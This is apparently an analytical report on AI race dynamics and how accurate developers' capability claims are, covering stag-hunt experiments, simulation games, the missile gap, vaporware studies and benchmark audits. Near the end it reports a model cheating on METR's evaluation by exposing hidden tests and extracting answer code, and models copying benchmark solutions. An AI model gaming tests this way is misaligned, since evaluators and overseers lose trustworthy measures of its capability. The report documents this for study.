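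The experiment has other limits as evidence about AI companies. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt rivals and the public. Every participant had a rival, so the results don't show whether competition itself makes people less careful. The experimenters also didn't control what rivals did, so even the finding about copying is an association, as Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge.

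### When players can talk first

Baliga and Sjöström showed that fear of a few committed racers can spread to everyone in a stag hunt. Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, tested this game with 160 participants at the University of Birmingham. Each participant played once against an anonymous partner, choosing between options X and Y, which stood for building weapons and holding back. In each session of 20 people, 2 had a low cost of building and did better by building regardless of their partner's choice, 8 had a medium cost, and 10 had a high cost. Participants knew these numbers but not their partner's cost.

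Khan varied the size of the high cost and whether partners could communicate. In half the sessions, the high cost was low enough that, in theory, fear would spread to the whole group and everyone would build. In half the sessions, partners could exchange typed messages for three minutes before choosing. The table shows how many people built.

| | No messages | Three minutes of messages |
|---|---|---|
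| Fear should spread to everyone | 26 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Fear need not spread to everyone | 22 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

Without messages, 26 people built where the theory predicted 40, and chance could easily explain the difference from 22 (p = 0.36). Khan suggests that participants may not have followed the chain of reasoning far enough. The incentive to follow it was also tiny. Under Khan's payoffs, a high-cost player who expected only the low- and medium-cost players to build would gain about 8 pence on average by building. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether fear would spread when the stakes are high.

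People who expected their partner to build were more likely to build themselves, as they should be in a stag hunt. But Khan asked about these expectations only after participants had chosen, so some may have given answers that justified their choice.

Messages reduced building to 3 in 40 in both versions, a very large effect for cheap talk. But they probably did not work as the theory describes, with fairly tough players announcing that they are hawks. That behavior would not be stable under Khan's payoffs, because a medium-cost player would lose 3.2 points on average by saying "Hawk" but only 2.5 by saying "Dove" and then building. Each group of 40 also included four low-cost players, who always earned more by building. Since only three people built, at least one of these four did not build, even though building would have earned them more.

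The conversations may explain the difference. In three minutes, two people can explain the payoffs to each other, make promises and judge whether the other seems sincere. A company's public announcement is closer to the model's single word than to a conversation, because it goes to everybody at once and few listeners can question it. So Khan's result is better evidence for direct talks between rival developers or governments than for public statements. It also concerns intentions, since participants had a secret cost of building but no secret progress to exaggerate or hide.

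### Announcements by an outsider

In 2015, 200 people at a university in Mexico City played a similar game, with a hawkish and a dovish option. In the first half of the experiment, 101 of them played without an outsider, and the others played in groups of three that included one. The outsider learned one side's cost of being hawkish and then publicly announced one of the two options. Some outsiders were provocateurs, who earned more if the side whose cost they knew was hawkish and the other dovish. The rest were peacemakers, who earned more if both sides were dovish. Everybody knew which kind of outsider was in their group.

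Baliga and Sjöström's model of third parties predicts that a provocateur will make the hawkish announcement only when the side it knows about is wavering, or about 11% of the time in this game. It also predicts that a peacemaker will have no influence. In the experiment, provocateurs made the hawkish announcement about half the time, and their choice had no significant relation to what they knew, so their messages carried no information about the wavering side. Players still became more hawkish after hawkish announcements and more dovish after dovish ones, whoever made them.

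| Outsider | Hawkish choices |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Provocateur | 34% |
| Peacemaker | 19% |

The provocateurs had no significant effect overall, apparently because their hawkish and dovish announcements roughly cancelled out. The peacemakers cut hawkish choices by about half, although in theory they should have changed nothing.

This is probably because the announcement gave both players the same idea. In a stag hunt, it makes sense for each player to follow a public suggestion if they expect the other to follow it, even if it came from somebody who knew nothing. A widely heard call to race or to pace could affect AI developers in this way without telling them anything about their rivals.

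This effect may not last. People who had first played 12 paid rounds without an outsider still responded to provocateurs, but not detectably to peacemakers. Peacemakers rarely made hawkish announcements, so there was little to compare their dovish ones with. Partners also changed every round, so nobody could build a reputation for honesty or troublemaking, whereas a company's chief executive can.

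Khan ran two further experiments with a third party who recommended an option. In some versions, more people chose the aggressive option after the third party joined the game, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Khan's possible explanations include that players ignored the recommendations, or that the peaceful option looked safe enough without them. These experiments therefore offer little support for the prediction that what a third party says makes conflict more common overall. The evidence that a third party can calm two rivals is stronger, but it comes from a single experiment.

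### Secrecy and broken agreements in simulation games

In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, players can steal from each other, sign treaties and work in secret, none of which was possible in these experiments. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Usually 8 to 12 players form four teams, which represent the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among AI projects, and it can keep either decision secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. Most teams try to reach "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

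In most games, teams said one thing in public and did another in private. In a typical case, a company signed a treaty against advancing AI capabilities before the safety research was complete, then continued in secret. Companies told governments that safety was important but often gave it low priority in their own research. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

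Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events, and whether a team doing secret research won or lost often depended on whether it could keep hackers out. A rival that can steal a model does not have to rely on what its developer says about it, although the developer's claims may still influence what the rival decides to steal.

Even when all research was public, the companies almost always raced to advance their technology as quickly as possible. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from reaching the most advanced AI. The attacker might have learned how close the leader was from published research or by spying. These attacks resemble the preventive war in Patell and Guest's model, and accurate information was enough to provoke them.

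However, hidden strength sometimes seemed more dangerous than visible strength. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that building up cyberattack capabilities could be more destabilising than building up armed forces. They suggest this may be because teams had to build up their armed forces in public but could often develop cyber capabilities in private. Players may also have seen a cyberattack as a less serious breach of the rules and so been quicker to use one.

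Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop advanced AI jointly. When one did, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply or try to cheat. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity chose to cheat. The facilitator made cheating harder if the players had put more effort into verification. Agreements also became weaker when a Republican replaced a Democrat as US president, because other countries could no longer rely on earlier promises. Players had the best prospects when they recognised the danger early, built trust over several years and then negotiated a treaty with rigorous verification. Even then, a dice roll usually determined whether the AI was safe.

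The game's rules produced some of these results. The designers set up the game so that companies would race unless governments acted early, and gave each team its own conditions for winning. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as implicitly zero-sum, although it also has outcomes in which everybody loses. A team that breaks a treaty in the last few minutes avoids the consequences that a real government or company would face afterward. The high rate of cheating is therefore weak evidence about how often real agreements would fail.

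The reporting method adds to the uncertainty. The three facilitators had helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and then wrote about the patterns they remembered. They had completed written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Terms such as "usually" and "in most games" are their impressions, not counts. They also did not run matched games with public and secret research, so it is impossible to tell whether openness caused the companies to race or they would have raced anyway.

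At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and many players came from groups already worried about AI risks. Even these players never delayed deployment. But they may have been acting as they thought a company would, rather than as they would if they ran one. The games are probably better evidence of what informed people expect AI developers to do than of what developers will do.

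Simulation games can also suggest responses that simpler experiments don't allow. Participants in the online race could respond to a rival's progress only by choosing Safe or Unsafe. A team in Intelligence Rising could steal the rival's model, ask its government for help or blockade the supply of chips. If real governments and companies have similar options, a claim to be close to a breakthrough could provoke theft or sabotage even if no rival speeds up its own research.

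## Historical evidence from missiles and product announcements

Real rivals have far more at stake than players in a game, and historians can sometimes check claims that nobody could check at the time. The best-documented example is the missile gap, the American belief between about 1957 and 1961 that the Soviet Union was building intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) much faster than the United States.

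### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an ICBM. In October the same type of rocket launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American commentators would compare the Chinese developer DeepSeek's new AI model to that launch in 2025. The missile and the satellite were both real, and anyone with a suitable radio could hear Sputnik. Later claims by Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, were harder to check. In January 1959 he said that ICBMs were in serial production, and in November he told journalists that a single factory had produced 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year.

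American intelligence agencies had to estimate how many missiles the Soviet Union really had. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA, 1975) recounts in an internal history that concern in the White House and Congress led it to schedule three major estimates for late 1959. Two of them gave more weight to the number of launchers than to the number of missiles. This change was sensible because a missile cannot be fired without a launcher. Even if Khrushchev's factory had been real, its output would have been weak evidence of how many missiles he could fire.

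In an annex to the estimate of June 1961, the CIA (1961) explained that its missile estimates relied much more on indirect evidence and ideas about how Soviet planners thought than its estimates of many other weapons did, and that the trends were "at best only dimly seen". Satellite photographs settled much of the question of Soviet missile strength that summer, helped by reports from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who was spying for the West. As a result, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961), since published by the State Department, made a "sharp downward revision" in the estimate of Soviet ICBM strength.

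| Date of American estimate | Soviet ICBM strength |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | Able to have 500 missiles ready by 1961 or 1962 |
| June 1961 | Air Force: about 120 launchers; CIA: 50 to 100; Army and Navy: a few at most |
| September 1961 | No more than 25 launchers |

Even 25 was probably too high. According to a later estimate in the State Department's collection, the Soviet Union deployed its first ICBM at only four launchers, all at one site. The Americans' longer-range forecasts were better. In May 1961 the CIA expected 200 to 400 launchers by mid-1964, and the later estimate for that date was 205 to 235. The agencies' main mistake was to assume that the Soviet Union would build its first, clumsy ICBM in large numbers instead of waiting for a better one.

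Soviet boasts about missiles were also partly true. The State Department's text of the September estimate describes a "massive capability" to strike Europe and other nearby targets, and projects 350 to 450 launchers for shorter-range missiles by 1962 or 1963. Soviet propaganda had encouraged Americans to believe that the Soviet Union could threaten the United States in the same way.

### How much of the build-up came from Soviet claims

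President Eisenhower gave the US ICBM programme the highest priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik, and not because of anything Khrushchev had said. The CIA's talking paper *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argues that the agencies' estimates contributed to the crisis, but that its cause was the effect of rapid Soviet advances in rocketry and space flight on officials, legislators and the public. The CIA had an interest in this conclusion because its estimates had been wrong, but the explanation is plausible. Sputnik proved that the Soviet rocket worked, which made it easier to believe that the Soviets had hundreds of them, although the satellite was no evidence of that.

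The disagreement among American agencies in June 1961 helps to separate the effect of Soviet claims from that of rivalry between the armed services. All the agencies had heard the same speeches, so the speeches cannot explain why the Air Force's figure was so much higher than the Army's and Navy's. The Air Force would operate the American ICBMs and had most to gain from a large Soviet force. The Army and Navy were competing with it for money. The services may also have honestly disagreed about how to read poor evidence, but each service's reading suited its budget. Gresham, writing for Warfare History Network, says that until the late 1950s the services' opinions often took precedence over the CIA's.

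Domestic politics mattered too. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. In February 1961 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters there was no gap, but in March Kennedy asked Congress for more missile submarines and twice the production capacity for Minuteman, a new ICBM. He could still defend this as a precaution, but that became harder after the CIA lowered its estimate of Soviet missiles in September. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. David Halberstam recounts in *The Best and the Brightest* (1972) that White House staff thought 450 would be enough, while McNamara defended 950 as the smallest number he could safely take to Congress.

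Fear of future Soviet missiles was still reasonable and may explain part of the later build-up. The size of that future force also depended on what the United States did. The State Department's earlier *National Intelligence Estimate*, which set out alternative Soviet programmes, warned that Soviet planning beyond 1961 would be "substantially affected" by the growth of American forces.

Soviet missile claims probably made the American build-up larger and faster, but they did not start it, and it continued after officials stopped believing the claims. Even without Khrushchev's claims, Sputnik would have alarmed the public and the Air Force would have wanted missiles, though nobody can say how many the United States would have built.

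Khrushchev's missile bluff may have slowed the Soviet side of the race. In January 1960 he announced that he would cut the armed forces by 1.2 million men, and argued that missiles made this safe. Boasting about missiles was much cheaper than building them, and it helped him hide Soviet weakness while his engineers worked on a better design. The bluff worked only as long as the United States could not count his launchers, and it gave the Americans a reason to build more missiles of their own.

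Correcting the false claim also had risks. In October 1961 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly and accurately that American nuclear forces were far superior to the Soviet Union's, which showed Khrushchev that his bluff had failed. The next year Khrushchev secretly sent medium-range missiles to Cuba. Historians generally think his motives included narrowing the American lead and defending Cuba, though he would have known about the lead without Gilpatric's speech.

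### The German bomb that nobody claimed to have

The wartime race for an atomic bomb shows that a race can continue without boasts. Two chemists in Berlin discovered fission in December 1938, and Germany began military research on it. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. American and British scientists had good reason to fear that they were behind.

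In 1942, German officials decided that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and kept only a modest research programme. The United States set up the Manhattan Project that summer. Germany had no reason to announce its decision, and its silence could not reassure anybody, because a country close to a bomb would have been silent too. American investigators following the Allied armies found convincing evidence that Germany was not close to a bomb only in November 1944, when they captured a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg.

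Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* treats a delay of this kind as a reason for firms to keep racing. Here the delay lasted over two years, and the project continued even after the news arrived. Better information might have prevented the race in 1942, but by late 1944 the project's leaders wanted the bomb for use against Japan, and some were already thinking about the Soviet Union. Joseph Rotblat, who left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, seems to have been the only scientist there to resign because Germany was no longer a competitor.

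In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He inferred that their work had become secret and wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a bomb project. Soviet spies had already reported on the British work, so Flerov's letter was not the only reason for the Soviet programme. But his inference was correct, and it shows that a sudden end to publication can reveal more to a rival than another paper would have.

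### When states reveal a secret weapon

A state that reveals a secret weapon may impress its rivals, but it also helps them prepare. Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020) that states in a long peacetime competition are more likely to reveal a capability if it can be duplicated and if the adversary may be unable to counter it. They were responding to a literature that, according to their abstract, mostly held that states have few incentives to reveal such capabilities.

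Suppose a weapon is worth 10 to a state in a war, and revealing it now brings political influence worth 3. If the adversary then has probability *q* of neutralising it, the expected loss is 10*q*, so revealing it is worthwhile only if *q* is below 30%. If a second weapon could do 60% of the same job, the state would lose only 4 if the first were neutralised, so revealing the first is worthwhile as long as *q* is below 75%.

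The same reasoning may explain why AI developers publicise cyber capabilities. If a developer reveals a flaw in a browser, the browser's maker will fix it, and the attack will stop working. But if the developer's model can find many such flaws, the developer can reveal one to prove that the model is capable without giving up much of its value.

Revealing a weapon may also teach rivals how to build it. In *Correspondence* (2020), a published exchange with Green and Long, Allison and Herzog raise the risk that the technology will spread. This risk is larger if the hard part was discovering that it could be done.

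Sometimes the sender wants its rival to react. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, describes revealing a capability to provoke competitors into spending on defences based on an incomplete understanding of it. If this works, the rival spends more but gets little for the money. An observer who saw only the spending might conclude that the claim had sped up a race, when the sender had meant to slow its rival down.

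### Vaporware as a way to stop competitors

Companies have a similar motive to discourage rivals. Vaporware is a product that a company announces long before it is available, or never delivers. Customers may wait for it instead of buying a competitor's product, and a potential competitor may decide not to enter the market. The theory of vaporware is therefore mostly about claims that make rivals give up, whereas the worry about AI is that claims will make rivals speed up.

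*Vaporware as a Means of Entry Deterrence* (Haan, 2003) models an established company that knows whether it has a new version of its product and a potential entrant that does not know, and shows that bluffing can be an equilibrium strategy. In an illustrative example with numbers that are not from the paper, half of established companies have a new version, entering the market costs 2, and an entrant earns 5 if there is no new version and nothing if there is. Entry is then profitable on average as long as the chance of a new version is below 60%.

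If every company announced a new version, the entrant would still put the chance that an announcement is true at 50% and would enter. But if only two thirds of the companies without a new version bluff, that chance rises to 60%, and the entrant is indifferent between entering and staying out. A bluffer might gain 4 by keeping the entrant out and lose 1 when customers discover the truth. If an announcement keeps the entrant out a quarter of the time, bluffing then gains nothing on average, so some companies without a new version will bluff and others won't. This hurts companies that do have a new version, because the entrant ignores three quarters of their announcements too.

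Haan finds that the possibility of vaporware can hurt consumers even when the new version exists, although its overall effect on welfare is ambiguous. In other models, bluffing benefits the bluffer under narrower conditions.

- An announcement can cut sales of a company's existing product. For this reason, Bao (2008), in *Vaporware*, finds that bluffing is worthwhile only for a company with a small market share whose new product would be a large improvement. This contradicts the usual picture of vaporware as a weapon of dominant companies.
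- Lying can damage a company's reputation. Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2005), in *Vaporware*, examine how far this restrains it.
- A company may not know whether a new product would sell. In *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware*, the established company and its rival each have a private opinion about this. An announcement could then backfire by persuading the rival that the market is worth entering.

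### How late announced products were

A product's lateness is easy to measure, but it does not prove that the company's announcement was deceitful. In *Truth or Consequences* (2001), Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao studied 123 important software products that companies had announced in advance between 1985 and 1995. They found that 47% arrived more than three months late, and that large companies were less likely to have such delays. They concluded that some companies seemed to be using vaporware deliberately to discourage competitors.

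Many of the delays must have had innocent causes. *When Is a Preannounced New Product Likely to Be Delayed?* (Wu, Balasubramanian and Mahajan, 2004) cites a 1995 survey of 8,000 American software projects in which 84% ran late, went over budget or lacked promised features, and more than 30% were never finished. A developer that misses a date may simply have misjudged how long the work would take, as many do.

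Wu and colleagues looked for motives by sending questionnaires to 1,252 people, mostly senior marketing executives, at computer hardware, software and telecommunications businesses. They asked about the most recent product each business had announced in advance, and got 113 usable answers. About 70% of the products were late, by an average of 9.3 weeks and at most a year. The table shows the change in delay associated with each additional point in a characteristic's rating. The model allows for products that arrived on time, so these figures are only approximate changes in weeks.

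| Characteristic | Change in delay | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement meant to pre-empt or answer a competitor | +0.46 | 0.016 |
| New product would take sales from the company's existing ones | +0.47 | 0.035 |
| Company dominates its market | −0.44 | 0.084 |
| Partners can punish a delay | −0.62 | 0.083 |
| Departments coordinate well | −1.12 | below 0.001 |
| Senior managers insist on punctuality | −0.41 | 0.016 |

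Announcements with a competitive purpose were less reliable, as the theory of vaporware predicts. But Wu and colleagues point out that a company rushing to answer a rival may announce a product before working out the details, and then be late without having meant to deceive anyone. The survey cannot distinguish haste from bluffing. Coordination had the largest coefficient, which suggests that ordinary disorganisation matters at least as much as strategy, though the coefficients are hard to compare because each characteristic has its own scale. The second row surprised the researchers, who had expected companies to hurry when customers were holding off buying until the new product came out. They suggest that managers became wary of replacing a product that still sold well.

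The survey also relies on executives' accounts of their own companies, and fewer than one in six returned the questionnaire. Executives embarrassed about a bluff may have been less willing to reply or to admit the motive.

Companies lose market value when they miss dates. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 101 companies that announced delays, whose market value fell by an average of 5.25%. On average, investors are also sceptical of announcements from the start. *Assessing the economic worth of new product pre‐announcement signals* (Prasad Mishra and Bhabra, 2001) found that share prices rose after announcements that contained evidence and were hard to reverse, but did not react to bluffs that lacked such evidence. If AI investors are as discerning, an unsupported claim will do little to make them push a rival into racing.

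### How competitors reacted

Some announcements provoke others. Wu and colleagues cite research by Kohli in which about a quarter of advance announcements responded to a competitor's announcement or launch. One of their examples is Boeing's response to the giant airliner that became the Airbus A380. Boeing announced a stretched version of its 747, withdrew it in favour of a smaller and faster aircraft, then put that on hold as well, and built neither.

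In *New Product Announcement Signals and Incumbent Reactions* (1995), Thomas Robertson, Jehoshua Eliashberg and Talia Rymon asked managers in the United States and Britain whether, how aggressively and in what form they responded when a competitor announced a product in advance. According to Wu and colleagues, the reaction depended, among other things, on the responding company's commitment to that type of product and the patent protection available. Companies also sometimes responded by changing something other than the product, such as price or advertising. A price cut increases competition but doesn't necessarily speed up development.

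Tone seems to matter as well. Hultink and Langerak's *Launch decisions and competitive reactions* (2002), a survey of 73 Dutch managers, found that competitors reacted more strongly to launches they perceived as hostile or as a sign of commitment. They reacted faster, though not necessarily more strongly, to launches they thought had serious consequences for them. Managers who had fought back hard may have remembered the launch as more hostile than it was. *The impact of new product launch strategies on competitive reaction*, by Debruyne, Griffin and colleagues, found that competitors reacted to two thirds of launches. Both studies concern products that had reached the market, so they probably overstate how often competitors react to words alone.

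### Which lessons apply to AI

A claim about an unreleased AI model resembles Khrushchev's claim about his factory, because outsiders know that the technology works but not how much of it the speaker has. In both cases, a real demonstration can make a much larger claim more credible. AI developers also have several audiences, as Khrushchev and the software companies did, and some may be more sceptical than others. Share prices barely moved in response to an unsupported product announcement, but the missile gap was useful to politicians and generals whether or not it existed. Claims of AI capability may therefore most influence people who already wanted a reason to spend.

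American satellites could settle the argument about missiles because launchers are large and countable. Satellites can also photograph a data centre, but not what the models inside can do. Evaluators working inside AI companies come closer to providing that evidence, but only if developers let them in and let them publish. Otherwise, a false belief about a rival's unreleased models could last until their release.

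AI developers release new models every few months, so customers may soon be able to test a claim about the next one, whereas Khrushchev's bluff survived for more than two years. The investments that a claim provokes last much longer. A developer that starts building a data centre because of a rival's announcement will probably finish and use it even if the announcement proves false, much as the United States kept building Minuteman missiles.

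Vaporware deters competitors that can still stay out of the market. The leading AI developers have already spent enormous sums and are unlikely to leave because of a rival's boast, so such boasts would mainly deter smaller companies and their investors, if they deter anyone.

Finally, a software company that rushed out a product in the 1990s mainly risked losing money and annoying its customers. The studies of product announcements therefore contain no evidence about whether companies would hold back to avoid a disaster that could harm all of them. The missile race did risk such a disaster, but the main danger came from using the weapons, and each government could believe that having more of them made it safer. If developing advanced AI is itself dangerous, a developer that hurries in response to a false claim may cause a disaster even if no rival attacks.

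## How accurate AI developers' capability claims have proved

Outsiders can test an AI model as soon as its developer releases it, so they check many capability claims within days or months. These checks don't show how often claims are wrong overall, because failures to reproduce a score make news and successful reproductions rarely do. In most documented cases of inaccurate claims, the developer reported a real result but had chosen the test conditions itself, used a faulty test, or claimed more than the test had measured.

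### Results that depend on the test conditions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out each game's rules and goal, and it scores well if it needs few moves compared with people. OpenAI gave Astra's score as 99.9%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, got both that score and 62.7%, using different harnesses (the software that connects a model to the games). Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. With that second harness, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, even with reasoning switched off.

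OpenAI had complained about the standard harness five weeks before it launched Astra. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, after every move and eventually dropped the oldest moves too, so the model had to keep working out the game afresh. OpenAI's products don't do this. The complaint is reasonable, and the standard score therefore understates what customers can get from the model.

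Astra's score is not directly comparable with those of other models because it came from a different harness. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, set Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both from the standard harness. A footnote disclosed that Astra had used OpenAI's harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that the comparison with Sol had spread widely without that caveat, including in The Next Web's own coverage.

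| Model | Standard harness | Harness with better memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% (13.3% on the public games) | 38.3% on the public games |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 99.95% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Astra scored twice as high as Opus 5 on the standard harness, but that lead disappears in the last column. Opus 5's score there comes from Strands Agents, which makes the harness it used and so has an interest in a high score. If that score is right, Anthropic's model could already do what OpenAI presented as a breakthrough, given suitable software. The scores of 99.9% and 30.2% were both accurate, but a rival that took the gap between them as the size of OpenAI's lead would have been badly misled.

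Developers have also announced scores for models that customers could not use. In December 2024 OpenAI said that its model o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics on which most rivals scored about 2%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the test, measured about 10% for the version OpenAI released the next April. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness, more computing power or a different set of problems. BusinessGhana noted that OpenAI had also published a lower score in December that matched Epoch's.

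The o3 model that customers received scored 10% on FrontierMath, compared with the 25% OpenAI had announced. For a rival, the higher score was more informative because it showed what OpenAI could do with more computing power, and newer OpenAI models soon outperformed o3. But outsiders had some reason to distrust the 25% result. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems. OpenAI had also seen many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3. According to The Decoder, only a verbal agreement barred the company from training on them, though Epoch kept a separate set private.

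When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. LMArena complained that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to voters, though Meta had called it "an experimental chat version" in its announcement (both quoted in Willison, 2025). The ordinary version ranked below older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google when LMArena tested it (Wiggers, *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models*). Meta denied inflating its results. The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

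### Small leads and moving numbers

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the Astra launch post and found that OpenAI had changed several scores within hours. It lowered the score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the hardest FrontierMath problems from 87.8% to 78%, which widened Astra's apparent lead from about 10 points to 20. By the next day Fable's score was 83%, and a later version gives 87.8% again. Astra's reported hallucination rate fell from 4.2% to 2% and then went back up. Some changes helped competitors, including higher scores for two Anthropic models on a medical test.

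OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points and that it had been correcting its figures. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, considered late changes normal but wanted companies to say what they had changed. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, suspected that OpenAI might have been rerunning tests under different conditions to get better numbers. The archived copies don't show which explanation is right, but they do show that some of the claimed leads are too small to mean much. On the coding test DeepSWE, for example, OpenAI's table lists Astra at 74.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, billed as a much smaller model, at 73.8%.

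The table also gives each model's best score at any reasoning level. This probably explains why Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was 98.6% in the draft that OpenAI sent to journalists and 99.9% in the published post, since ARC Prize measured exactly those scores at the "max" and "high" settings. Choosing the best of several results raises a score even if the settings make no difference. If a model's true score is 50% and chance typically moves each result by two points, the best of six results will average about 52.5%. An equally good competitor's model that was run only once would score about 2.5 points lower on average.

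### Faulty tests

An accurately reported score can still mislead if the test is bad. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix 500 real faults in open-source software, and developers routinely quoted their scores on it when they launched models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) described an audit of 138 problems that o3 had often failed. Experienced engineers found serious defects in 59.4% of them. One test required a specific function name that wasn't in the instructions.

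That makes 82 defective problems, or about 16% of the set. A model that solved all the others would score 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so further real improvement would hardly have shown up.

The audit also found an error that could inflate scores. When OpenAI probed its GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all three could recite details of some problems or solutions, so that material had been in their training data. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI judged almost impossible. Those problems are worth 6.2 points, and the best published score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months. Memorization could therefore account for a rise of that size, though the audit doesn't show that it did. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the test "Flawed".

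OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks are broken. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Since about 70% of the tasks are sound, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

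*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, nevertheless reports that the center reproduced the scores OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4. That is good evidence that OpenAI ran the test properly, but no evidence that the test measures programming ability, which OpenAI itself came to doubt.

The usual remedy for memorised answers is to use new or secret questions. Astra's score fell from 100% on ExploitBench to 39% on OpenAI's new set of recent flaws, and Sol's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, so the drop does not measure how much the models had memorised. Astra beat Sol by a wide margin on both versions, which makes the claim that it is better at exploiting flaws more reliable than either score. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market of developers, testers and customers. Hiding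 a benchmark's contents in the simulation brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but further from it on a few. They offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not as evidence about real markets.

### When the model cheats

Outside testers can also fail to get a usable estimate of a model's capability. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way. In some tasks, Sol's draft answers included code that revealed the hidden tests, and in another, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts.

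| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The first figure is about a day and a half of work, and the last is almost seven weeks. The middle interval is so wide because discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but it based this partly on other test results that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review the text and could have blocked conclusions that rested on confidential information, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

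METR found an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, easier to evaluate. METR estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and judged the model an incremental improvement in line with the existing trend. If more capable models cheat more, or if evaluators run out of tasks hard enough to test them, outside checks will become less precise as developers' claims become more alarming.

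### Words that outrun the measurement

OpenAI called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", though its own table includes tests on which Astra trailed. Astra scored 61.2 on Artificial Analysis's general index, compared with 65.7 for Fable 5.1 and 60.9 for Sol, the model Astra replaced. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions, Astra scored 57.2% and Fable 5.1 scored 65%. Nobody can show OpenAI's slogan to be false, because whether Astra was the most intelligent model depends on which tests count as measures of intelligence.

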